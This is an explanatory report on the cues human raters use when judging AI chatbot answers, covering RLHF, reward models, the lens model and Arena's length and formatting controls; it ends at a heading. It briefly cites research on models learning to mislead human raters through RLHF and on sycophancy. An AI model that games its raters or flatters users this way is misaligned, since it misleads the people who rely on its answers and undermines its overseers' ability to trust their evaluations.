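# Which cues human raters use when they judge AI answers

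## What are people asked to rate, and what are the ratings used for?

Companies that develop AI chatbots ask paid workers, specialists and ordinary users to judge the answers. These raters either pick the better of two answers or give each one a score. Developers treat these choices and scores, called preference ratings, as a sign of which answer is better. They use the ratings to compare models and to train them, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model until it produces more of what raters reward. RLHF works as intended only to the extent that raters reward answers that are correct and safe. Raters often cannot see directly whether an answer is correct and safe, so they have to infer it from what they can see.

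A rater might compare two answers to the question of whether a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The first says in one sentence that the rectangular pan holds nearly twice as much. The second opens with a bold "Yes" and continues confidently through several paragraphs of baking tips under neat headings. The first answer is right for pans of equal depth, since the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches (π × 4.5²) and the rectangular pan has an area of 117. A rater with two minutes sees immediately which answer is longer, tidier and more confident, but checking the areas takes a small calculation that the rater has to think of doing.

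The wording of these two answers is invented, but the mistake is real. Surge AI, a company that sells expert ratings, describes a vote on the public comparison site Arena in which a user preferred an answer that called the two cake pans equal to one that explained the difference. Surge AI says the user chose the wrong answer because it looked more confident, though a single vote cannot establish the reason. The company also says it disagreed with 52% of 500 Arena votes it examined. That figure compares one group's judgment with another's, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in the result. The cake pan example is more useful as evidence because anyone can check the right answer without relying on the voters, which is not true of most rated answers.

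### Who does the rating

Small groups of paid workers produced the ratings behind some of the first chatbots. About 40 contractors wrote and compared answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Anthropic recruited workers through the online labour markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork. At one stage roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data, as Bai and colleagues (2022) report in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Anthropic's researchers chose whom to keep by how well the workers wrote and how varied their conversations were, not by the quality of their ratings. When the researchers checked afterwards, they and the crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

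The practice has continued on a larger scale. The system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 lists "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing" among the jobs of the company's paid workers, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records provisions in companies' documents. According to one estimate in The Nation (2025), Google had as many as 12,000 contracted AI workers, spread over seven to ten firms.

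Developers also increasingly pay for professional knowledge. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI companies to teach and grade models. One of these platforms, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals a week work through it, according to 凤凰网's Chinese feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026). But professionals may be given tasks outside their expertise. The feature follows a former journalist and marketer who first wrote model answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. After the client cancelled that project, she signed a new contract 45 minutes before the induction call for her next one. There she graded chatbot conversations, many of them apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising English, for tone and for how well the chatbot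 followed instructions.

Volunteers supply ratings too. On Arena, a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site then reveals the models' names. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that users had cast more than 10 million votes by June 2026. AI companies pay Arena for detailed analyses of how their models perform with its users. Anyone who presses the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in ChatGPT may also be a rater. OpenAI said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had used those clicks as one of the training signals for an April 2025 update.

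### What raters decide, and on what instructions

The simplest task is a choice between two answers. Some versions allow a tie, and others record how strong the preference is. For example, an evaluation tool from NVIDIA offers five options, from "strongly prefer A" to "strongly prefer B", and lets the rater mark both answers as bad or skip the pair. Bai and colleagues also recorded strength, but used it only to discard the weakest preferences, and the rest counted equally in training.

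In other tasks, people give a score. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people rate their confidence that an answer was correct at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Raters may also score separate qualities. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, separated accuracy, helpfulness and language, and the clinical study *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) paired an overall choice with ratings of accuracy and harmlessness. Raters can agree more often when they judge qualities separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Agreement does not show that raters are right, because they may all rely on the same misleading cue.

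Raters have little time for most of these tasks. Wu and Aji's expert raters took about two minutes per pair of answers, each 50 to 100 words long. In Wen and colleagues' study, people had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is far more than most people can read in that time. They had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Commercial work can allow even less time. In a survey of US data workers by the Communications Workers of America (CWA), more than half of those who worked to a time estimate felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they hadn't been adequately trained for. The union campaigns on behalf of such workers, so its sample may over-represent dissatisfied workers.

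The instructions often let raters decide what "better" means. Arena's *How It Works* guidance is to choose the answer that "best fits your needs". Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers for the "more helpful and honest" response and let them interpret that intuitively. They told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. Google's guidelines for people grading Bard, its earlier chatbot, were more explicit: "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." According to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, raters could rely on their current knowledge or a quick search, and one example in the training documents concerned doses of a blood pressure drug.

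Longer instructions help only up to a point. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) distinguish tasks that have one true label, such as counting how often a name occurs in a document, from tasks that draw on a person's own beliefs and experience. For the second kind, they argue, no guidelines can fully define the concept without losing touch with what people ordinarily mean by it. They cite a study of television violence whose researchers focused so heavily on agreement that they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. An overall rating of an AI answer is hard to write guidelines for because it combines both kinds of task, such as checking whether the pans are equal and judging whether a reader also wants baking tips.

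Developers have also differed over whose judgment a rating is meant to express. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), early projects treated raters as an extension of the designers' own judgment. OpenAI's InstructGPT team tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. By that standard, a vote for the wrong cake-pan answer is an error, but on Arena the same vote may accurately report what the user liked, even though it is a poor guide to which answer is correct. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that raters often have no settled preference and construct one on the spot from whatever the context suggests.

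### How ratings become training

Developers need human ratings most where no automatic check exists. Running a program can show whether it works, but there is no comparable test for a financial analysis or a piece of advice. This also makes the raters hard to check. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) notes that preference data have no true labels to compare each judgment with.

Since people cannot read every answer a model produces during training, developers usually build a substitute. They collect a large set of choices and fit a reward model, a model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, then

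P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it, pair by pair, to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the choices people made. Arena-style leaderboards use the same arithmetic but report scores on the Elo scale, which is also used in chess. Bai and colleagues give the conversion as about 174 Elo points for each unit of reward.

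The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing an answer. If 73 of 100 raters choose the long, wrong answer about cake pans, the best-fitting reward for that answer is one unit higher than the reward for the correct one, whether the raters admired the headings, trusted the tone or misjudged the areas.

In the next step, optimisation, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The resulting model is called the trained model in this report. Large developers combine several signals at this stage; OpenAI's include correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a shorter method that doesn't need a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on the recorded pairs, raising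 the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the original model. With both methods, the model learns from which answer raters preferred, and optimisation can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the trained model.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is what developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing this typically takes several experts working without a time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale. The second is the judgment of an individual person in a hurry, and the third is the reward model's imitation of that judgment. Training uses the imitation, and the criterion (the quality the rating is meant to track, measured independently of the rater) may never be used.

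### Cues and surface cues

Raters working in a hurry use cues to infer whether an answer meets the criterion. A cue is an observable feature of an answer from which a rater can infer its quality, such as its length, its layout, a confident phrase, the number of citations, or a visible step of arithmetic. A surface cue is one that somebody could change without changing whether the answer is correct or safe. The bold type in the wrong cake-pan answer is a surface cue because removing it would leave the answer just as wrong, whereas correcting the arithmetic would also change the conclusion.

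Wu and Aji's test materials show that some cues are much easier to notice than others. For a question about coping with stress, they prepared one answer with sound advice and misspelt words, and another in fluent English that recommended ten hours' sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen. Any literate rater will notice the misspellings, but a rater needs some knowledge, or the patience to look things up, to question the ten hours or whether John Zen exists.

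Length is harder to interpret because an answer may be longer due to padding or because it includes something useful, such as a safety warning in advice about a drug. A finding that raters choose longer answers doesn't show whether they prefer the length itself or the added content, unless the researchers varied one and held the other fixed.

Surface cues can still be useful, since even experts can't verify every statement from scratch. Writers who are careful with facts may also be careful with spelling, so bad spelling can be a fair warning. In *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019), crowdworkers read answers one line at a time and updated their rating as they went. Their first impressions were usually correct. They recognised most bad answers from the first line, but tended to wait until the second half of the text before judging a good answer. Those answers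 predate modern chatbots, though, and a language model can open a false answer as fluently as a true one, which probably makes first impressions less reliable now.

Relying on cues is thus unavoidable and often sensible. Because detailed answers are more often right, it is reasonable for a rater to give detail some credit, but not more than its link to correctness justifies. To tell whether a rater relies too much on a cue, researchers have to measure both how strongly the cue affects the rater's judgments and how well it predicts the criterion. Psychologists make this comparison with a method called the lens model.

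## How can a rater's weights be compared with what the cues are worth?

The lens model is a way of studying how people judge something they cannot observe directly. An unseen quality produces many observable signs, and a person combines them into one judgment, much as a lens gathers the light spreading from an object back to a point. The model began in research on perception. In the late 1920s and early 1930s, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Egon Brunswik studied how people usually judge the size and distance of objects well, even though the image reaching the eye changes with every step. Heider introduced the comparison with a lens, according to Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, and Brunswik made it a basis for experiments and measurement.

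When someone rates an AI answer, the criterion is the quality they can't see directly, such as whether the answer is correct. The cues are the visible signs of that quality, and the judgment is the rating. Cue validity is how strongly a cue is related to the criterion. If answers that show their arithmetic are right more often than other answers, visible arithmetic has positive validity. Cue weight, which psychologists call cue utilisation, is how strongly a cue is related to the rating when the other cues stay fixed. Achievement is the correlation between the ratings and the criterion over many answers. If it is 1, ratings and correctness rise and fall exactly together. If it is 0, they have no straight-line relation, and if it is negative, better answers tend to get lower ratings.

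Kenneth Hammond extended the model from perception to professional judgment in 1955. In his experiment, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of the patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median clinician's estimates correlated 0.47 with the criterion, the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. A straight-line prediction from those estimates would therefore have accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the scores (0.47 squared is 0.22). Hammond also calculated how strongly each inkblot feature correlated with the test scores and with each clinician's estimates. Comparing these two sets of figures is a way to look for the source of the errors, which may be that the inkblots hold little information about intelligence or that the clinicians use that information badly.

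Researchers estimate a rater's cue weights by policy capturing. They collect many judgments from one person, measure the cues in every case and run a regression to find the weights that bring the weighted sum of the cues closest to the person's judgments. A second regression, with the criterion in place of the judgments, gives the weights that would predict the criterion best.

Cue weights describe a pattern in a rater's judgments, not how the rater reached them. A rater who reads every word and one who glances at the layout could have similar weights. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* argues that research with the regression version has focused on the accuracy of judgments and neglected the process behind them, and proposes a more process-oriented model. This limitation matters less for reward models, because they too learn only from the judgments.

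### The lens model equation

Two raters can be equally inaccurate for different reasons. One may give the cues sensible weights but apply them erratically, while the other applies poor weights with great regularity. The lens model equation, in the form that Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964, separates these sources of error:

r_a = G R_e R_s + C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

Here r_a is achievement, and the other terms are as follows.

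- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. When the cues hold little information about correctness, R_e is low and even an ideal rater who relied on them would do badly.
- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the rater's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It falls when the rater treats answers with the same cues differently.
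- G is the matching index, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It equals 1 when the rater's weights are in the same proportions as the best weights. Doubling every weight leaves G unchanged.
- C is the correlation between the parts of the criterion and the judgments that the two regressions leave unexplained. It rises above zero when the rater notices something valid that the researchers did not measure, or combines cues in a useful way that a plain weighted sum misses.

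The equation follows from using regression to split the criterion and the judgments, each scaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the cues. The criterion and the judgments can therefore correlate only through their weighted sums or through their remainders. The weighted sums have standard deviations of R_e and R_s and a correlation of G, which gives the first term. The remainders have standard deviations of √(1 − R_e²) and √(1 − R_s²) and a correlation of C, which gives the second.

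To see how much each part can matter, suppose a rater scores many answers that vary in three cues: length, confident wording and sources that a reader could check. The cues are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the weights are the same as simple correlations.

| Cue | Validity | Rater's weight | Well-matched weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Confident wording | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
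| Checkable sources | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.78 |

With uncorrelated cues, predictability is the square root of the summed squares of the validities:

R_e = √(0.10² + 0.10² + 0.58²) = 0.60

The same calculation on the rater's weights gives consistency:

R_s = √(0.60² + 0.40² + 0.35²) = 0.80

For the matching index, multiply each validity by the corresponding weight, add the products and divide by R_e R_s:

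G = (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.58 × 0.35) / (0.60 × 0.80) = 0.63

Let C be 0.10, because the rater occasionally catches an error that none of the three cues reveals. Then

r_a = 0.63 × 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.35

Suppose the rater becomes perfectly consistent but keeps the same weights. R_s rises to 1, the second term disappears and achievement is 0.63 × 0.60 = 0.38, which is only a small gain. If the rater stays as inconsistent as before but adopts the weights in the last column, G rises to 1 and achievement becomes 0.60 × 0.80 + 0.05 = 0.53. This rater mainly needs to stop rewarding length and confidence. Averaging the ratings of many people who share the same poor weights would help little, because averaging cancels out errors that differ between people but leaves the shared weights in place.

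Low achievement can also come from the task. If R_e were 0.20, a rater with perfect weights and perfect consistency would reach an achievement of only 0.20. The same uncertainty arises in lie detection. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) used the lens model to test two explanations for people's poor record at spotting lies, that they rely on invalid cues and that liars give few valid cues away. Training might help judges who rely on invalid cues, but judges who have few valid cues to use need better information.

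### Results from other fields

People often match their weights to a task fairly well. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper, combined results from 259 task settings in 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. The typical study had about 19 participants who made 88 judgments each. These were the averages:

| Quantity | Average |
|---|---|
| Achievement, r_a | 0.55 |
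| Matching index, G | 0.81 |
| Consistency, R_s | 0.80 |
| Predictability, R_e | 0.79 |
| Unmodelled agreement, C | 0.05 |

The median G was higher still, at 0.91. The journal version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), analyses a slightly different set of 249 settings.

Many of those tasks were easier than rating an AI answer. About four-fifths of the settings came from laboratories, often with two or three cues and a chance to learn over repeated trials. G averaged 0.71 when participants had more than three cues, compared with 0.88 when they had fewer. When they had no chance to learn, G averaged 0.70 and achievement 0.44, compared with 0.85 and 0.60 in the learning studies. An AI answer has dozens of observable features, and raters seldom find out whether the answer they chose was correct, so the lower figures are probably the better comparison.

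*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) covers only studies in which the judges got no feedback. Across 31 studies, average achievement was 0.39, or 0.45 after corrections for measurement error and similar problems. The results vary too much for either average to reliably predict achievement on a new task. In one study, four weather forecasters' predictions of the daily maximum temperature correlated 0.96 with the actual temperature. In another, three pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their judgments had practically no correlation with how long the patients lived.

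Expertise did not reliably improve the weights. Karelaia and Hogarth found a lower average G among experts (0.68) than among novices (0.83), but the experts also worked on less predictable tasks. After they adjusted for such differences, expertise had no significant effect on matching or achievement, though experts were more consistent. A doctor who rates medical answers may still have an advantage that these figures don't measure, because a doctor can check the content directly. The unadjusted average C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, which is consistent with experts using information outside the researchers' list of cues.

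Several studies have replaced the judge with the weighted sum that best reproduces the judge's own decisions. This is the "perfect consistency" step of the worked example, and its expected achievement is G × R_e. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data that product averaged 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the people themselves. Kaufmann and Wittmann's *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (2016) also found that such substitutes did better than human judges. A reward model is a far more flexible substitute for raters, but it can have the same benefit, removing some of their inconsistency, and the same limitation, keeping the weights they share.

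### Two judgments with a known answer

A researcher can measure both how raters use cues and how well those cues predict the truth only where the truth is known. This is possible when raters judge whether a person or an AI wrote a text, because the researcher knows where each text came from. The cues people use can then be compared directly with the cues that distinguish AI writing from human writing, although authorship is not the same as quality.

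In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) asked people whether short self-descriptions were written by a person or by AI. The texts were like those on Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. Half came from real profiles, and half were generated by versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained on such profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Neither a bonus for accurate answers nor feedback after each text improved their accuracy.

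Participants still agreed with one another slightly more than chance would predict, which suggested that they shared some cues. The researchers fitted one regression to the participants' verdicts and another to the true source, using the same 15 features in both. The odds ratios from both regressions are below. A value above 1 means that the feature is associated with AI authorship, and a value below 1 means that it is associated with human authorship.

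| Feature of the text | Participants' verdict | True source |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Nonsensical content | 1.11 | 1.23 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.05 | 0.85 |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear relation) |
| Words about family | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear relation) |

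Participants were right to treat repetition as a sign of AI but gave it much less weight than it deserved. They took long words, rare word pairs and grammatical problems as evidence for the wrong kind of author. They also took mentions of family as a sign of a human author, though such words were about equally common in human and AI text. A regression on the features correctly predicted only 57.6% of participants' verdicts on new texts, so individual verdicts depended mostly on other things.

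The researchers asked a separate group whether each text seemed nonsensical or repetitive, without asking them to judge authorship. A rule that labelled a text as AI-written when at least a third of its readers flagged either fault was right 58.8% of the time. People could therefore partly see the valid cues, but did not rely on them enough when they judged authorship directly.

The researchers also used the captured weights to choose texts that would fool people. They generated many new AI profiles, predicted which ones readers would take for human, and sampled from the top fifth. Participants judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. Selecting profiles by the judges' cues made them more likely to be judged human but didn't change the criterion, who wrote them, since all the selected profiles were AI-written.

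The near-chance accuracy may not carry over to other texts or newer models. In *A moral Turing test*, participants recognised AI-written moral judgments more often than chance, even after the researchers made them sound more human. They still relied on first-person wording.

Language models can also give cues the wrong weight. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether several small open-weight models could tell if a human or an AI had written each of 300 short German chat messages. Students wrote 61 of the messages, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 wrote the other 239 under instructions to write as if in a private group chat. Laubrock then related 34 properties of the text to both the true authorship and the models' answers.

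G was negative in most of the models after post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. It was −0.49 for Gemma 3 4B, −0.58 for Gemma 3 12B and −0.61 for Qwen3. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a G of 0.37. The models with a negative G tended to answer "AI" when a message contained long words, many adjectives and hard-to-read sentences, although in this collection long words and adjectives were more common in the students' messages. Qwen3 already had a G of −0.53 before post-training, so post-training was not always the cause. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated picture of AI prose as stiff and formal, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

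People did much better on the same material in a separate experiment, where their responses ranked a random AI message as more AI-like than a random human message about 82% of the time. The messages therefore contained the valid cues, and the negative G values don't mean the task was impossible.

Laubrock's tests with hotel reviews are closer to the problem of rating answers. The models had to classify each review as written by a real guest or by someone who had never stayed at the hotel. After post-training, all four models in the analysis treated long, detailed reviews as more truthful, although length was almost unrelated to the truth (a correlation of 0.03). They gave no weight to the use of first-person pronouns, the most informative single cue (a correlation of 0.33 in absolute value).

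The same cue can also indicate different things in different kinds of text. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of some of the models to separate AI-written from human-written newspaper articles. When he applied the classifiers unchanged to the chat messages, they tended to rank human-written messages as more likely to be AI-written than the ones AI had written. A cue's validity in news articles therefore can't be assumed to hold for chat messages, and it may also differ between programming questions and medical advice.

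### Adapting the method to ratings of AI answers

Most AI ratings are choices between two answers, so the regression has to use differences between the answers. If answer A has 300 words and answer B has 100, the difference in length is 200 words. The researcher makes the same subtraction for confidence, headings, citations and every other cue, and then finds the weights that best predict the choices. The usual form is

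P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ w_j (x_Aj − x_Bj)))

where x_Aj is the amount of cue j in answer A, w_j is the weight of that cue and Σ means that the products are added up over all cues. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with each answer's reward written as a weighted sum of cues. If length has a weight of 0.5 per 100 words, for example, an extra 200 words add 1 to the difference in reward, and the chance that raters choose the longer answer rises from 50% to 73% when all the other cues are equal.

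To estimate what the cues are worth, the researcher takes pairs in which exactly one answer is correct and runs the same regression to predict which one it is. When both answers are correct, a preference for the longer one cannot be a preference for correctness, although it may be a preference for completeness or clarity. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses’ risk assessment judgements* used a version of the lens model equation for yes-or-no judgments, in which G is the correlation between two predicted probabilities and three terms replace the single C.

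Comparing answers to the same prompt removes a large source of confusion. Suppose programming questions tend to get long answers and high scores because the models are good at programming. Length would then seem to raise scores even if raters didn't care about it. When both answers respond to the same prompt, differences in topic and difficulty can't explain why one was rated higher. If raters score each answer separately, researchers can get the same benefit by subtracting the prompt's average score and average length from each answer's score and length.

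It also helps to control for which model wrote each answer, because a stronger model may write longer answers and make fewer mistakes. Raters who notice only the mistakes would seem to favour length. Researchers can control for the model by adding a term for its general strength to the formula above. The weight on length then comes from cases in which a model wrote more or less than usual, relative to its opponent. But if one model always uses headings and another never does, the data from those two cannot separate a liking for headings from a liking for the model. The adjustment also doesn't account for whether a model got a particular question right.

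A rewriting experiment deals with these problems more directly. The researcher changes only one cue in an answer, for example by removing the bold type and headings from the wrong answer about cake pans. One group of raters compares the original with a competing answer, and another group compares the plain version with the same competing answer. If the researcher assigns raters to the groups at random and the rewriting has changed nothing else, the difference in how often the two versions win is the causal effect of the formatting.

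The second condition is easy to meet for bold type but hard for length, because added sentences bring added content. A language model that does the rewriting may also correct the spelling or soften the tone. Researchers can have the model produce both versions, so that both reflect its tendencies, and check that the two make the same claims. The experiments others have run on reward models depend on the same precautions.

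Brunswik's principle of representative design gives a reason not to rely on rewriting experiments alone. He wanted psychologists to study how people function in their ordinary surroundings, and objected to their preoccupation with optical illusions, in which the experimenter has arranged for normally useful cues to mislead. A set of answers in which half the confident statements are false might measure the weight raters put on confidence very well, but it would exaggerate how often confidence misleads them if false statements are rarer in everyday use. Experimenters also tend to remove the correlations between cues that are normal outside the laboratory. In Karelaia and Hogarth's collection, cues were uncorrelated in 62% of the laboratory settings and in none of the field settings. Rewritten answers are therefore best for measuring cue weights, but measuring cue validities requires an unaltered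 sample of ordinary answers.

Preference data often include too few choices from each person for individual policy capturing, so researchers pool many people's choices. The pooled weight is an average, which can hide opposite uses of the same cue. When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to explain a verdict, about 7% of the explanations treated language errors as a sign of AI and about 5% as a sign of a human. A regression on everyone's verdicts combines the two groups and gives a weight close to zero, even though the cue may have influenced many people. The average may be what matters for training a single reward model, but it describes individual raters poorly.

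### Correlated cues and unmeasured content

Cues in real answers tend to occur together. A long answer is more likely than a short one to have headings, examples and citations, so the simple correlation between one cue and the ratings also reflects the effects of the others. Suppose a rater gives sources a weight of 0.60 and length a weight of 0, and the two cues correlate at 0.5. Length will still have a correlation of 0.30 with the ratings (0.60 × 0.5). A regression that includes both cues can recover the correct weights, given enough judgments.

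The regression weights become less reliable as the cues overlap more. If two cues correlate 0.9, the margin of error on each weight is more than twice what it would be if they were uncorrelated. The regression may then assign most of the weight to length in one sample and to headings in the next, while predicting the ratings equally well both times. It is safer to report the combined effect of the overlapping cues, or to separate them by rewriting the answers. Laubrock gives a similar warning about the 34 text properties, many of which overlap. The analysis can show which properties the models' answers vary with, but not which ones cause the answers.

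Adding more cues brings a different problem, because a regression with many cues will fit some accidental patterns. In Laubrock's chat messages, the 34 properties predicted authorship with an R_e of 0.56 in the messages used for the fitting, but only 0.40 in messages left out of it. A researcher who reported only the first figure would have overestimated how much the cues are worth.

Leaving out a relevant feature can distort the weights more than any of this. In the example of the rater who cares only about sources, a researcher who measured length but not sources would report a weight of 0.30 on length. Likewise, if raters check facts and longer answers are more often right, then in a study that doesn't measure correctness, part of their liking for correct answers will show up as a liking for length. If the longer answers in a collection are instead more often wrong and raters notice some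 of the errors, a real preference for length will look weaker than it is.

Cue weights may not capture what raters learn by reading closely. Software can count words, headings and links in a million answers, but it cannot easily record that a rater worked out the areas of two cake pans. A successful check of that kind raises C instead. In the lens studies, C averaged 0.03 when researchers gave participants the cue values and 0.13 when participants had to find or infer the cues themselves. AI raters also have to find the cues themselves, so the second average hints at how large C could be for them. If surface cues explain few of their choices, the raters may be erratic or they may be reading the content. Having the same person judge some pairs twice helps distinguish these cases, because an erratic rater will change verdicts more often than a careful reader.

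### When the criterion is missing

Karelaia and Hogarth excluded studies that had no data on the criterion, because R_e, G, C and achievement cannot be calculated without it. Much research on AI preferences has the text of the answers and the raters' choices, but no independent check of whether the answers were correct. Researchers can use such data to estimate the raters' cue weights and consistency, but cannot compare those weights with what the cues are worth.

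A sound criterion comes from a method that does not depend on the cues under study, such as running the program, calculating the area of the pan or having specialists trace each claim to a reliable source without a time limit. More opinions do not automatically provide one. If specialists decide which answers are correct after a quick look, they may rely on the same confident wording as ordinary raters, and that wording will then seem a more valid cue than it is. Karelaia and Hogarth left out studies that used other people's judgments as the criterion for one person's, and rates of agreement between AI raters likewise cannot serve as a measure of achievement.

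The researcher also has to choose a criterion before calling a cue misleading. Headings, for example, may not predict whether an answer is correct but may predict fairly well whether it is easy to read.

Cue weights alone reveal little about a rater's achievement. In the worked example, the rater's weights were 0.60 for length, 0.40 for confident wording and 0.35 for checkable sources, with a C of 0.10. With the validities in that example, achievement was 0.35. If the validities had been 0.45, 0.30 and 0.26, in the same proportions as the weights, achievement would have been 0.53. If long and confident answers had been wrong more often than others, with validities of −0.30 and −0.10, and checkable sources had a validity of 0.50, achievement would have been about zero. The cues predict correctness about equally well overall in all three cases, and a researcher who had only the ratings would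 estimate the same weights and the same consistency in each, so a finding that raters prefer longer answers can't distinguish between them.

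## Do raters prefer longer and more formatted answers?

Longer answers win more votes on large public comparison sites, and formatting brings a smaller advantage. Arena and the data company Scale AI have both estimated how much length and formatting influence their users' votes. Neither checked whether the answers were correct, so their estimates don't show whether longer or more formatted answers are more likely to be correct.

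### Arena's style control

In 2024 a small model, GPT-4o-mini, ranked surprisingly high on Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS, in *Does style matter?* (2024), looked for an explanation in the style of the answers. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site at the time, already ranked models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each model a strength β. It now added the differences between the two answers to the same formula:

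P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_A − β_B + Σ γ_k z_k)))

Here z_k is the difference between the answers in feature k, and γ_k is the weight of that feature. LMSYS used four features: the length in tokens and the numbers of headings, list items and bold passages. It divided each difference by the sum for the two answers. An extra 20 tokens therefore count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60 = 0.33) and for very little between answers of 500 and 520 (20/1,020 = 0.02). It then normalised the results so that the weights could be compared. These were the weights in 2024:

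| Feature | All four together | Formatting only | Length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

The weights are normalised, which usually means that each one is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase. If so, between equally strong models, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins 56% of the time when the formatting is the same. An answer with one standard deviation more of each of the three kinds of formatting wins about 52% of the time when the length is the same.

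The second column shows that the weight on one cue can easily include the effect of another. Lists had a weight of 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression but only 0.031 when it included length, because long answers tend to contain more list items. Adding formatting hardly changed the weight on length. Most of the apparent appeal of lists in these votes therefore came from the length of the answers, or from whatever else the long answers contained.

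When style was controlled for, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone lifted Claude 3 Opus to 8th, whereas controlling for length alone lifted it only to 14th. A small weight on style can move a model many places if its style consistently differs from that of other models.

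LMSYS said it aimed to separate style from substance, but acknowledged that the regression can't do this completely. A worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question longer and often better, so the length coefficient includes some of the effect of the better reasoning.

The weights barely changed in the following months. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues) added emoji and emotional tone to the regression and reported weights of 0.238 for length, 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029, about the same as headings, and emoji had almost no weight. With these extra controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7, whose style is plainer, rose.

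By October 2026, the style-controlled ranking had become the default view of the text leaderboard, according to *Chatbot Arena*, a page on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Reference. But according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company switched its web-search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added corrections for votes cast mid-conversation, one for favouring the answer on the left and one for favouring a model from the same company as the earlier replies.

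### Scale AI's version, with waiting time

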